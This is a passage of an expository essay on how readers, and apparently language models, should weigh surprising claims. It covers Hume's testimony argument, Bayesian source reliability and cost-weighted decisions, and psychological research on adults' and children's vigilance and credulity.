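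Hume wrote that he would believe in eight days of darkness over the whole earth in 1600 if authors in all languages agreed on it and travellers brought the same story from every country. He would not believe that Queen Elizabeth had died, lain buried for a month and returned to rule England, even if her doctors, the court and Parliament all confirmed it. He explained that the darkness resembled known kinds of decay in nature, while human "knavery and folly" were common enough to account for the story about the queen. Under Bayes' rule, the reports of darkness are also stronger evidence, because no single plot or mistake could produce matching records in every language, whereas a single plot at court could produce all the testimony about Elizabeth.

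Independent witnesses are much harder to find than Babbage's argument suggests. Arif Ahmed's *Hume and the Independent Witnesses* (2015) argues that even witnesses who have not colluded lack the kind of independence that would threaten Hume's argument. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), which explains Ahmed's paper, adds that probably no real case meets the formal requirement. Witnesses can share a cause of error without speaking to each other. If fog on a Scottish loch makes one person mistake a floating log for a monster, everyone else on the shore is more likely to make the same mistake. Two websites can likewise rely on the same faulty encyclopedia entry, or publish articles that the same language model wrote.

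Even a small chance of copying removes most of the value of a second report. The source in the table has a likelihood ratio of 990. If there is a 10 percent chance that a second such page copied the first, it will repeat a false claim about 10 percent of the time, almost always because of copying, and its likelihood ratio falls from 990 to about 10. If the chance of copying is 50 percent, the ratio falls to about 2. Locke made the same point without numbers when he wrote that "no probability can rise higher than its first original". He praised the rule in English law that courts could accept a certified copy of a record but not a copy of a copy. A model that finds the same claim on five pages should therefore check whether they share a source before counting them as five pieces of evidence.

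### How a claim changes trust in its source

So far the reader has known how reliable the source is, but usually the reader has to estimate this, partly from what the source says. The king of Siam trusted the ambassador until a single claim led him to call the man a liar. Price allowed for such reactions. He wrote that good testimony makes an event as probable as the testimony is reliable, but that some kinds of event can make us doubt whether the testimony is good.

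Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann put this into a simple model in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). A source is either reliable, in which case it makes a claim only if the claim is true, or unreliable, in which case the truth has no effect on what it reports. Suppose that a reader is 90 percent confident that a website is reliable, and that an unreliable site would make this particular claim 10 percent of the time. After reading the claim, the reader should revise both opinions:

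| Probability of the claim before | Probability that the site is reliable, after | Probability of the claim, after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 99% |
| 10% | 90% | 91% |
| 1% | 47% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 8% |

A claim raises the reader's trust in the site if it already seemed more than 10 percent likely to be true, and lowers that trust if it seemed less likely than that. The threshold is 10 percent here because an unreliable site would make the claim at that rate anyway.

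This is reasonable as long as the reader's background knowledge is right. If it is wrong, the reader counts every true correction as evidence against its source. Suppose the site makes a second claim, on another subject, that the reader also gave a probability of 1 percent beforehand. The reader would have raised that to 48 percent if the claim had come first, but raises it to only 9 percent after another surprising claim, because the reader already distrusts the site. If both claims are true, the reader has rejected two facts and discarded a good source. A model with an old knowledge cutoff could treat an accurate news site this way, since much of what the site reports would be new to it.

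Ulrike Hahn and colleagues, in *How Good Is Your Evidence and How Would You Know?* (2018), distinguish two ways to judge a source: by whether its claims match one's expectations, and by whether they turn out to be true. The second way avoids the trap because it does not depend on the reader's beliefs. The king could have checked some of the ambassador's other stories with a second traveller. A model could check how accurate a retrieved text's site has been on claims that other evidence has since settled.

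Doubt about a single source also limits how far its evidence should change a reader's mind, however impressive that evidence looks. In *Probability Theory* (2003), the physicist E. T. Jaynes discussed a telepathy experiment in which a woman guessed 9,410 of 37,100 cards correctly, when about 7,420 would be expected by chance. Luck could not plausibly explain the difference. Jaynes still did not believe in telepathy, because the result also made error and deception more probable, and they had been far more probable than telepathy to begin with. If telepathy starts at one in a million and trickery at one in a thousand, and either would produce the result, trickery remains a thousand times more probable afterwards. More correct guesses would not change that ratio, since a trick could produce them too.

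The same limit applies to a document, where precise figures, named experts and footnotes are weak evidence if someone inventing the claim would have included them too. Earman, for example, writes that even hundreds of millions of witnesses would not convince him of alien abductions, since their stories resemble one another in ways that television can explain, but that pieces of a flying saucer would sway him. Physical evidence helps because it is much harder to produce by mistake or imitation than another story.

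A reader who gives a claim a probability of exactly zero cannot learn from any evidence, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Earman accuses Hume of this error, arguing that Hume treated uniform experience as certainty. Physicists don't treat it that way, since they still pay for experiments to look for proton decay even though nobody has observed it. Millican answers that Hume recognised stronger and weaker proofs, and cites a letter in which Hume wrote that a stronger proof overcomes a weaker one. Earman had quoted that sentence but left out the clause about stronger proofs.

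Whatever Hume meant, a reader can easily avoid assigning a probability of zero. If the odds that water freezes at 100 degrees are one to a trillion, one report with a likelihood ratio of 990 raises the probability to about one in a billion, and the reader still rejects it. Four independent reports of that quality would raise it to 49 percent. A tiny probability protects the reader from the text about water almost as well as zero does, and it would have let the king learn about ice.

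### What each mistake costs

A probability does not settle what to do, because credulity and dogmatism can do very different amounts of harm. Let p be the probability that the text is true, *a* the cost of following a false text and *b* the cost of rejecting a true one. Following the text has an expected cost of (1 − p) × *a*, and rejecting it has an expected cost of p × *b*. Following is the better choice when its expected cost is lower, which means when

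p / (1 − p) > a / b

The left side is the odds that the text is true. If following a false text is about as bad as rejecting a true one, as it is for a museum's opening year, the reader should follow the text whenever it is more likely true than false. If following a false text is a hundred times worse, the reader should follow it only if the odds are better than 100 to 1, a probability of about 99 percent.

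Suppose a nurse asks a model for a child's dose of a medicine. The model has learned that the dose is 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight, but a retrieved page gives 10. Doctors might have raised the dose since the model's training data ended, or someone might have misplaced a decimal point. If the odds that the dose has changed were 1 to 100 before the model read the page, and the page has the likelihood ratio of 990 from the earlier example, the odds become 9.9 to 1, which is a 91 percent chance that the new dose is correct. An overdose would do 1,000 units of harm, while a dose that is too weak would do 10, because the nurse could correct it the next day. These harms require odds of 100 to 1, so the model should not recommend the new dose, even though it is probably correct.

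The nurse could also check the manufacturer's official label. Assume that the label gives the correct one of the two doses 99 percent of the time, that its errors are independent of the page's, and that the delay costs 1 unit:

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Follow the page | 92 |
| Keep to the old dose | 9.1 |
| Check the label, then decide | 2.0 |

If the label agrees with the page, the odds rise to about 980 to 1, and the new dose is safe enough to use. If it disagrees, they fall to about 1 to 10, and the old dose is better. A check is valuable because its result can change the decision. If one had been copied from the other, agreement would not change the odds, and the check would have wasted the nurse's time.

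If a perfect check adds a loss of 1 unit, checking is best when the new dose has a probability between 10 and 99.9 percent of being right. Outside that range the nurse should act without checking, giving the old dose if the probability is lower and the new dose if it is higher. Even a page that is 99.5 percent likely to be right is worth checking, because an overdose is so much worse than a weak dose. A model seldom has exact values for these losses, but it can often estimate that one mistake is about a hundred times worse than the other, which is enough to choose here. If the child needed treatment immediately and the delay added a loss of 20 units, the nurse should give the old dose and check afterwards.

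## How do adults check what they read against what they know?

Few people calculate odds while they read the news. They have quicker ways to decide what to believe, which Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) call "epistemic vigilance" in their paper of that title. The researchers argue that other people are wrong about as often as we are and know things we don't, so we would benefit from believing them blindly if they were always honest. But speakers sometimes gain by misleading listeners, and if listeners had no defence against this, they would stop benefiting from listening.

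Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. We trust strangers not to walk into us, but we still pay some attention to where they are going, and more when somebody looks aggressive or distracted.

### Checking the claim and its source

*Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* (Mercier, Majima and colleagues, 2019) describes plausibility checking as one of the most basic ways people evaluate what they are told. The listener compares a claim with existing beliefs, and the more the two disagree, the more likely the listener is to reject the claim. Nobody has time to compare a new claim with everything they know. Sperber and colleagues suggest that understanding a sentence already brings some related knowledge to mind, and that the check reuses it. Suppose Andy believes that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells him that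 Gil is 22. To make sense of this, Andy recalls how long doctors train, so he notices the conflict with Gil's age without having to look for it.

Andy now has to give up either his belief about Gil's job or some of his trust in Lucy. Sperber and colleagues expect people to make the smallest change that restores consistency. If a drunk in the street reports a white elephant around the corner, most listeners will find it easiest to reject the claim. But if Gil himself says he is 29, and Andy had guessed a few years less, Andy can most easily revise his guess. When a trusted source contradicts a firm belief, neither change is small, and people usually have to think consciously about which one to make.

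A good source must know the truth and be willing to share it. People judge very quickly whether someone is trustworthy. In one experiment that Sperber and colleagues describe, participants judged strangers' trustworthiness from photographs, and their judgements after a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with judgements made without a time limit. These quick judgements are not necessarily accurate, and research on lying shows that even trained people find it hard to spot a liar from their behaviour.

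A source's obvious motive can be more useful. Gierth and Bromme (2020), in *Beware of vested interests*, tested this with a kind of table that only 30 to 40 percent of people read correctly in earlier studies. In their example, 98 patients got better on drug A and 49 did not, while 63 got better on drug B and 21 did not. Many people notice the 98 and choose drug A, although two thirds of its users recovered, compared with three quarters of drug B's.

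The participants saw a similar table about chocolate milk and memory, with a tweet from a man who drew the wrong conclusion from it. When he was presented as a lobbyist for a chocolate milk company, people read the table better if he defended the product than if he argued against it. Which side he took made no such difference when he was presented as a university scientist or a spokesman for a health insurer, even though the insurer also had an interest in the matter. So suspicion of a source can make people examine the content more carefully, but perhaps only when they can immediately see what the source has to gain.

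### How an argument gets past a rejection

The plausibility check uses only the knowledge that a sentence brings to mind, so it can reject a claim that the listener's other beliefs support. An argument can correct this by bringing those beliefs to mind. In an example from Sperber and colleagues, Andy remarks that his friend Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend. Barbara thinks he does but expects Andy to disagree if she says so. Instead, she answers that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy may have known about the visits without connecting them with a girlfriend. Once he makes the connection, the conclusion he had doubted fits what he already believes, and he doesn't need to trust Barbara's opinion to accept it.

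Trust can also overcome an initial rejection, as Mercier and colleagues showed in a pilot study with 151 Americans. Participants judged which of two squiggly lines was longer, and some pairs were misleading. After each answer, they saw answers attributed to one or more earlier participants, which the researchers had invented to make the source look reliable. They could then change their minds before learning the truth. On the tenth pair, 71 percent first chose the wrong line. Of these, 82 percent switched if their source had been right every time, and 80 percent did if six out of seven earlier participants agreed on the other line. Only 58 percent switched when the source was a single person who had been right whenever confident. On average, 74 percent switched, even though they could see the lines for themselves.

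Such trust is hard to pass on. In the main experiments, Mercier and colleagues asked American and Japanese participants to persuade somebody else of their answer to the tenth pair. Most of those who had adopted the expert's answer didn't mention the expert's record. Other participants, who read a description of that record instead of watching the expert get the answers right, deferred significantly less. Readers of a web page are usually in a similar position, since the page may describe its author's qualifications but seldom lets them watch the author being right. A logical argument is easier to pass on because each new listener can check it.

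### How far a distant estimate moves people

Numerical estimates allow a more exact test of plausibility checking, because researchers can measure both how far a claim lies from a person's own opinion and how far the person then moves. In the usual experiment, the participant makes an estimate, sees someone else's, and makes a final one. The result is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

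The weight of advice is 0 if the participant ignored the advice and 1 if the participant adopted it completely. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, used questions about the dates of historical events. In his sample question, a person first estimates that the Suez Canal opened in 1905, then learns that an adviser said 1830. The average weight in his first study, with 30 students, was 0.27, which would change this person's estimate to 1885. Averaging the two dates would have given about 1868, one year before the canal actually opened.

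In the second study, Yaniv chose advice at different distances from each participant's first answer. He divided the 48 participants into a more and a less knowledgeable half by the accuracy of their first answers:

| Average weight of advice | Near (24 years away on average) | Intermediate (50 years) | Far (94 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More knowledgeable half | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Less knowledgeable half | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

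The people who knew more gave distant advice about half the weight they gave near advice. Those who knew less showed no clear pattern, perhaps because they had little to check the advice against. In a third study, where the computer produced the advice by adding or subtracting a fixed number of years, both groups gave less weight to more distant advice, though the decline was less steep.

The most distant advice still moved people furthest, even though they gave it less weight. Multiplying the knowledgeable group's weights by the average distances gives shifts of roughly 8, 14 and 16 years. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, confirmed in six experiments that the shift kept growing with distance. They also found that people gave little weight to advice very close to their own estimate, and tended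 to keep the estimate and become more confident in it.

Average weights between 0.2 and 0.3 are common in this research (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022), but they hide how differently people respond from one question to the next. In Yaniv's first study, the weight given to advice was 0.3 or less in 58 percent of cases but 0.7 or more in 22 percent. Himmelstein and Budescu therefore model the process in two stages. A person first decides whether to ignore the advice, adopt it or compromise, and then chooses a weight only if compromising.

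People have reason to give less weight to advice that is far from their own estimate, since by Bayes' rule an improbable claim needs better evidence. But the participants discounted advice too much. Their advisers were also students and were slightly more accurate, with an average error of 50 years compared with the participants' 56. Yaniv calculated that the best average weight on the advice would have been 0.44. He attributes the difference to people knowing the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. Even with too little weight, the advice cut the participants' average error from 56 to 45 years, and more weight would have reduced it only slightly further.

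The third study also offers some evidence that participants could tell helpful advice from misleading advice. Half of the advice pointed towards the truth and half away from it, at the same distances. Knowledgeable participants gave the most distant advice a weight of 0.27 when it was helpful and 0.18 when it was misleading. They must have drawn on something besides distance, and Yaniv suggests they could remember more facts that supported the helpful advice.

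Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people formed an opinion of an adviser quickly and then revised it unevenly, so a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. This makes it even easier for a reader with outdated beliefs to dismiss a good source.

### Do people believe everything at first?

Contrary to the theory of epistemic vigilance, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued, following Spinoza, that people accept a statement as soon as they understand it. In his view, they can reject it afterwards, but that takes effort, and if something distracts them they keep believing it. Descartes had held that people first understand a statement and only then decide whether to believe it.

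Gilbert, Krull and Malone tested this in 1990 by teaching people invented words that supposedly came from the Hopi language. Participants read sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word "true" or "false". Sometimes a tone sounded as that word appeared, and they had to press a key. Later, they tended to remember false sentences from these interrupted trials as true, but they did not tend to remember true ones as false. In 1993, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone used crime reports in which the colour of the text marked some statements as false. Readers who were hurried or distracted later took many of these statements to be true, and the prison terms they recommended shifted in line with them.

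If Gilbert is right, checking is an extra step that people take when they have time and energy to spare. Sperber and colleagues object that people who trust by default would still need to recognise when to doubt, which already takes vigilance. They also point out that participants in the first experiment had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov repeated the test in 2005 with statements that would be informative if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

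The participants in Gilbert's experiments could not have known that any of the statements were false, because the researchers had made them up. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don't have to believe everything you read*, therefore repeated the procedure with statements about the real world. Everyone is certain about some of them, such as that perfume contains scents (true) or that soft soap is edible (false). Most people have to guess about others, such as whether toothpaste contains sulphur. Distraction reduced correct answers about false statements from 55 to 45 percent when people had to guess, as Gilbert would predict. When the false statements contradicted firm knowledge, correct answers fell only from 83 to 79 percent, which was not statistically significant. However, the result was close to the usual threshold for significance, and an experiment with 36 participants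 could easily have missed a small effect.

The second experiment removed the labels and told half of the 38 participants only to memorise the sentences. That half later judged the truth of the sentences as accurately as those who had tried to remember which were true. Participants were correct 82 percent of the time with or without distraction.

Richter and colleagues then looked for signs of checking in a task where it could only get in the way. Three-word sentences appeared one word at a time, and at some point the participant had to say as quickly as possible whether the latest word was spelled correctly. Whether the sentence was true had nothing to do with the task. If readers check automatically, though, a false sentence should prepare them to answer "no" and so slow them down when the right answer is "yes". In the first version, with 32 participants, they took 893 milliseconds to approve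 a correctly spelled word that completed a false sentence, and 744 if the sentence was true. A second version showed the words faster and found interference in both directions:

| Last word completes | Time to say "correctly spelled" | Time to say "misspelled" |
|---|---|---|
| A true sentence | 697 ms | 758 ms |
| A false sentence | 912 ms | 790 ms |

Differences in word association did not explain the delays. They might have, since "perfume" and "scents" belong together and "soap" and "edible" do not, so the researchers had chosen true and false sentences whose words were about equally related, judging by how words occur together in large collections of text.

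Isberner and Richter extended the result in *Can readers ignore implausibility?* (2013), using short descriptions of plausible and implausible everyday events. One experiment again asked about spelling, and the other asked only about the colour of a word, which requires no reading. In both, implausibility interfered with positive answers, and the word's predictability did not account for this.

These experiments show that adults detect a conflict with firm knowledge within about a second, even when they have no reason to look for it. They do not show that readers disbelieved the sentence, since a slow answer about spelling is evidence only that something in the sentence disrupted them. Richter and colleagues write that their results limit the scope of Gilbert's model without refuting it, because distracted people still took false statements for true when they knew little about the subject.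 They suggest that lay people are often in this position with medical information. Plausibility checking offers little protection to readers who know nothing about a subject.

### When people have the knowledge and don't use it

People sometimes miss a false claim even when they know the correct fact well. In the best-known example, published in 1981, Erickson and Mattson warned participants that some questions would contain a mistake, then asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most people answer "two", though they know that the ark was Noah's.

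The error is known as the Moses illusion, and it depends on the false word being nearly right. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures with a famous story about water, whereas few people would fall for a question about Nixon's ark. This fits the account in Sperber and colleagues, where readers check a text against whatever knowledge comes to mind as they understand it. The question is about the number of animals, so readers think of pairs of animals and probably never consider who built the boat. In the sentence about edible soap, by contrast, the reader's attention is on the false claim itself. The water text falls between these two cases. It states its false claim openly, but 100 degrees is an important temperature for water, so a hurried reader might miss the error.

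Repetition can also weaken the influence of knowledge. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have met it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Psychologists long assumed that this happened only when people didn't know whether the statement was true. Fazio, Brashier, Payne and Marsh tested this assumption in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015). Students first rated how interesting some statements were, then judged the truth of these statements mixed with new ones, and finally took a test of general knowledge. Repetition made false statements, such as that a sari is the short pleated skirt that Scots wear, seem truer even to students who picked the correct answer ("kilt") in the test.

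Fazio and colleagues compared two explanations of how this happens. In one, people search their memory first and rely on how easy the statement feels to process only if they find nothing. In the other, they start from that feeling of ease, which repetition increases, and consult their knowledge only when the feeling doesn't settle the matter. The second explanation fitted the answers better. The students often judged the statement without searching their memory, although they still knew the right answer and had not come to doubt it.

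Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille tested the effect of repetition in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?* (2022), using statements as absurd as the one in their title. Participants judged statements they had encountered five times slightly less false than equally absurd new ones, but still rated them as false. Repetition could matter more for a claim near the middle of the scale, where a similar shift might move a reader from doubt to belief. On the web, copies of an article can repeat a claim many times while adding hardly any evidence for it.

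### Which mistake people make more often

Despite all these routes to false belief, experiments on news suggest that people are more sceptical than credulous. Pfänder and Altay combined 67 articles, with 194,438 participants in 40 countries, in *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (2025). People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large difference. They were also better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations, which indicates a moderate bias towards rejection.

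The participants knew that they were judging accuracy, which probably made them more wary. Such experiments also tend to include a far higher proportion of false stories than everyday news does. If most reports were true, the same wariness would lead people to doubt more true ones.

Levy (2022), in *In Trust We Trust*, argues on similar grounds against trying to become more vigilant. He discusses an anonymous anthropology professor on Twitter whose death from COVID-19 shocked many academics in 2020, until it emerged that a neuroscientist had invented her. Levy disagrees with a professor of genetics who had been taken in and wrote "we should have known". He argues that scientists have to take most of what they read on trust, because nobody has the time or the range of skills to check more than a tiny part of it, and that they do better to investigate only what strikes them as odd. They would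 lose more knowledge through deliberate suspicion than through the occasional hoax. He accepts that the argument would fail if fraud became common enough, and restricts it to communities that are good at filtering out deception. Academic journals meet that condition better than unfiltered search results do.

Attempts to teach people vigilance support part of his worry. Hoes and colleagues, in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), tested 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage about misinformation all lowered belief in true claims as well as false ones.

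Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, tried to avoid this side effect. To write a playbook describing how false claims persuade, they had a language model label the persuasive tactics in 214,646 professionally fact-checked claims in 51 languages, then grouped the tactics into 13 families. Appeals to authority and to emotion were the most common, each appearing in about 65 percent of the claims. Conspiracy theories tended to appear with fabricated information and appeals to fear. The full briefing teaches people these patterns and reminds them that a persuasive tactic does not make a claim false, since the same tactics appear in true claims.

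The researchers randomly assigned 749 American adults to this briefing, to one of three others or to none. Each person then rated how believable 20 claims were on a scale from 1 to 7. Guo and colleagues measured discernment as the average rating of true claims minus the average rating of false ones. These are the changes that the full briefing produced, compared with no briefing:

| Claims | Change in discernment | 95% confidence interval |
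|---|---|---|
| All | +0.23 | not significant (p = 0.39) |
| On unfamiliar topics | +0.42 | 0.03 to 0.80 |
| On familiar topics | +0.04 | −0.43 to 0.50 |

The evidence that the briefing did not make people cynical is stronger than the evidence that it sharpened their judgement. Average belief in true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five groups. Belief in false claims fell by 0.23 points, but the improvement in discernment over all claims was too small to distinguish from chance. The gain on unfamiliar topics is more credible because the researchers registered that test in advance, though participants reported their familiarity only after the briefing. Participants who received a briefing about tactics were also less likely to finish the experiment (85 percent against 92), so those who remained may have been more motivated.

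If the gain is real, it appeared among claims that people knew little about, where plausibility checking is weakest. But a language model generated all the false claims, and they made up 13 of the 20 claims each person saw. Someone who recognises persuasive tactics may be worse at spotting a plain error such as the one in the water text, which uses no such tactics.

Guo and colleagues also gave the briefings to language models, and for them the reminder mattered a great deal. On claims about which Gemini 2.5 Flash reported no factual knowledge, the full briefing widened the gap between its ratings of true and false claims from 0.88 to 1.96 points. A briefing on the tactics without the reminder narrowed the gap to 0.44, because the model's average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82 while its rating of false claims did not fall.

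## How do children respond when told that something impossible is true?

When researchers ask young children what can happen in real life, the children rule out many things that adults accept. They do this even though they have much less knowledge than adults to check a surprising claim against. Many of them also believe in Santa Claus and the Tooth Fairy, which is why people often assume, wrongly, that they will believe almost anything.

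### What children think cannot happen

In 2007 the psychologists Andrew Shtulman and Susan Carey asked children aged 4 to 8 whether a person could do certain things in real life. Some were ordinary, such as eating an apple, some were improbable, such as keeping a lion as a pet, and some were impossible, such as walking through a brick wall. The children agreed with adults about the ordinary and impossible events but not the improbable ones. Four-year-olds denied the improbable events nearly as often as the impossible ones, and six-year-olds denied them about half the time, as Pabla, Shtulman and Friedman (2025) recount in *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality*. Even eight-year-olds accepted them less often than adults did.

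Low probability alone doesn't produce these denials. In their review *Denying the possible*, Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues (2026) point out that children generally understand that someone reaching without looking into a bag of ten blue marbles and one red one could draw the red one. They can see the red marble, but they have to work out for themselves how anyone would come to own a lion.

The wording of the question might also have misled the children, because "could" sometimes refers to what is allowed. A child who says that nobody could keep a peacock may mean that nobody should. Pabla and colleagues therefore asked some children whether such things had ever happened, and others whether a person's claim to have done them could be true:

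| Question | Ages | "Yes" answers about improbable events (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone have a pet peacock? | 4–7 | 29–42% |
| Has someone ever had a pet peacock? | 4–7 | 15–28% |
| Somebody said they had a pet peacock. Could that be true? | 5–7 | 11–24% |

Each row covers four improbable events. The children denied them at least as often when the question had nothing to do with permission, so they apparently weren't just saying that the events were forbidden. The last question, which is the most like judging a report, got few "yes" answers, although the children accepted nearly all claims about ordinary things such as wearing a hat. The youngest also tended to deny that anybody could cheat in a game or break a plate on purpose, or had ever done so, though they had probably seen such things happen.

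Goulding and colleagues compare several explanations. Children may search their memory for a similar event and call something impossible if they find none, as the king of Siam did when told about ice. This fits the finding that children are more willing to accept a pet zebra after hearing about a pet elephant, but it doesn't explain why they deny that cheating is possible, since they have seen it. Another explanation is that young children don't yet separate what cannot happen from what should not. That accounts for their answers about cheating, but it suggests that they should deny the possibility of immoral acts most strongly, and they deny that of improbable ones more.

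Children in China and Iran also denied that improbable events could happen. Religious children are more likely than secular ones to accept miracles in religious stories, but studies in Colombia, Iran and the United States found that the two groups made similar judgments about other impossible events. Culture seems to have more effect on whether children think people can break social rules. In a study that Pabla and colleagues cite, older American children accepted that a person could break such rules, while Nepalese children as old as 11 often denied it.

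Researchers dispute whether young children confuse the improbable with the impossible. Stahl and Feigenson (2024), in *Young children distinguish the impossible from the merely improbable*, tested 335 two- and three-year-olds without asking them what was possible. Each child got a toy from a machine whose contents they could see, and toys of that colour were common, rare or absent in the machine. Children were much better at learning the toy's name when its colour had been absent, making the result impossible, but an improbable result gave no such advantage. In The Public's Radio's *Impossible, you say?*, Shtulman replies that children find the distinction harder when they have no physical evidence in front of them. Both findings can be right, since a child may notice a violation while watching it and still be unable to judge a description of one, which is all that a reader of a document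 has.

### Trusting an adult who is wrong

Three-year-olds can be surprisingly trusting when an adult makes a claim about something ordinary. In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony* (2010), Vikram Jaswal and colleagues hid a sticker under one of two cups. An adult either told the child that the sticker was under the empty cup or silently put an arrow on that cup. The child then looked under one cup and kept the sticker if it was there. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Young Children Are Especially Trusting of Things They're Told*, children who saw the arrow soon learned to ignore it. Of the 16 who heard the false claim, nine chose the empty cup in all eight rounds, which a child who guessed would do about once in 256 games.

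Jaswal and colleagues concluded that young children have a special bias towards believing what people say. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* (2019) offers another explanation, that children shown an arrow may have trusted the adult as much as children told in words where to look. A child who trusts the adult can decide that an unfamiliar arrow marks the empty cup, and so find the sticker. Words such as "it's under the red cup" are much harder to reinterpret.

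Most three-year-olds will believe an adult even over what they have just seen. In *Dealing with conflicting information* (2010), children watched an adult hide a toy and then heard the adult say it was somewhere else. Most of the three-year-olds searched where the adult said, while four- and five-year-olds searched where they had seen it hidden.

Most three-year-olds seem to understand what it means for a statement to be false, so a lack of this understanding probably does not explain their responses. Mascaro and Morin (2015), in *Epistemology for Beginners*, tested this in France with a coin hidden in one of two boxes. A puppet said which box it was in, and the experimenter then said that this was not true. A child who just disregarded false statements would have to guess, but one who understood falsity would choose the other box. Of 32 three-year-olds, 23 chose the other box. In a later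 study, the experimenter said that the puppet was mistaken, and three-year-olds chose correctly 86 percent of the time.

In a harder task, children heard that a frog believed the coin was in the red box, that an elephant thought the frog was mistaken, and that the elephant was mistaken. Four-year-olds correctly chose the red box in 73 percent of trials, and five-year-olds did so in 96 percent. Even on the simpler task, 10 out of 13 two-year-olds followed the puppet after the experimenter had said that its claim was not true, perhaps because they didn't yet know the word "true".

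Mascaro and Morin conclude that three-year-olds understand falsity but are too trusting to suspect it. Small children depend on a few adults for food, comfort and information, so they would lose a lot by distrusting them. The experiments were also easier than the sticker game, because a second, more authoritative speaker pointed out the error, whereas in the sticker game the children had to decide for themselves that the adult was wrong.

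This credulity is compatible with children's denials of pet peacocks. A pet peacock is unusual no matter who reports it, but a sticker under a red cup is ordinary, so the only reason to doubt the claim was that the adult had been wrong before. Children seem to use plausibility early but take longer to learn when a particular source will mislead them.

### When children accept a counterintuitive claim

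Children are more sceptical when a claim contradicts the appearance of something familiar. In *More than Meets the Eye*, Lane, Harris and colleagues (2014) showed 95 children aged 3 to 6 ordinary objects such as a rock. After the child identified each object, an adult in a video claimed that it was something else. Half the children heard a plain statement, for example, that the rock was soap and people wash their hands with it. The other half heard that it looked like a rock but "really and truly" was soap.

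The researchers then used deceptive objects, such as soap made to look like a rock, to test whether the children understood that things may not be what they seem. Children who understood this well accepted about half of the earlier claims, while those who understood it poorly accepted fewer than half. Children also believed the adult more often when the adult had acknowledged the misleading appearance.

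Lane and colleagues present this openness as a sign of conceptual growth, and it is one, because nobody can believe that the ground is part of a sphere without understanding that appearances can mislead. But every claim about the objects in the videos was false, so the children who understood more also believed more falsehoods. The adult's acknowledgement was not evidence about the rock, since somebody inventing the claim could easily say the same words.

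In Lane and Harris (2015), *The Roles of Intuition and Informants' Expertise in Children's Epistemic Trust*, children gave some weight to a speaker's expertise, but much more to whether the claim was ordinary or counterintuitive. Experts on animals or on manufactured objects told 192 children aged 3 to 8 about unfamiliar creatures and devices, some with ordinary abilities and others with counterintuitive ones. The children rated their belief from 0 (very sure it can't do that) to 3 (very sure it can). Their ratings averaged 2.16 for ordinary abilities and 1.44 for counterintuitive ones, compared with 1.87 when the expert was speaking about their own subject and 1.73 when they were not.

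Older children were more sceptical of the counterintuitive claims, apparently mainly because they started out more doubtful, rather than because they paid less attention to testimony. At the end, Lane and Harris asked each child about similar abilities that no expert had mentioned to that child. The youngest were a little sure that these were impossible, and the oldest were very sure. Averaged over all ages, belief was about 0.7 without testimony and 1.4 with it, and the difference was almost the same in every age group. The children had just heard several strange claims from experts, which may have made the unmentioned abilities seem less strange. If so, the difference understates the influence of testimony.

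Preschoolers can also trust direct evidence over an adult's word. In *Children's Causal Inferences From Conflicting Testimony and Observations*, an adult recommended one block to make a machine work, but the children saw evidence in favour of another. When the other block worked every time, most children chose it. Their choices also depended on the adult's confidence and the strength of the evidence, and the experience affected how much they trusted that adult later.

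### What children would lose by doubting everything

A child who rejected every counterintuitive claim would not believe that a piece of soap is really a rock, but could not learn much science either. Nobody can see germs without a microscope, and the ground looks flat. Paul Harris and Melissa Koenig argued in 2006 that children learn from testimony that the Earth is a sphere and that thinking depends on the brain, because they can't observe either for themselves. They added that children learn about God and the afterlife in much the same way. Children must be willing to believe in things they can't see to learn about germs, but this willingness doesn't help them decide which invisible things exist.

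Even when children accept such a claim, they may change it to fit what they already believe. In a study published in 1992, Stella Vosniadou and William Brewer interviewed 60 American schoolchildren about the shape of the Earth. Most said it was round, but when asked further questions, such as where a person would end up after walking in a straight line for many days, fewer than half consistently described a sphere with people living on its surface. Some still believed that people live on flat ground. They described either a hollow ball with people standing on flat ground inside it, or two Earths, a flat one that we live on and a round one in the sky.

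Gavin Nobes, Georgia Panagiotaki and others have since argued that confusing questions and drawing tasks produced many of the children's odd answers about the Earth. They found that adults gave some of the same answers. The children may therefore have had scattered pieces of knowledge rather than a complete but mistaken picture. Either way, repeating a claim correctly is poor evidence that a child has understood it.

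Explanations can help children accept surprising truths. Goulding and colleagues describe an experiment about cauliflower juice, which young children tend to call impossible. Explaining how a juicer works, with apples as the example, made no difference. Children became more accepting when the example was pickle juice, which showed both how to make juice and that people make it from strange things. In another study, children whose parents had discussed how unusual events might happen, for instance by taming a lion from birth, were more willing to accept improbable events. With either method, children were still far less willing to accept improbable events than ordinary ones.

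### Checking the claim

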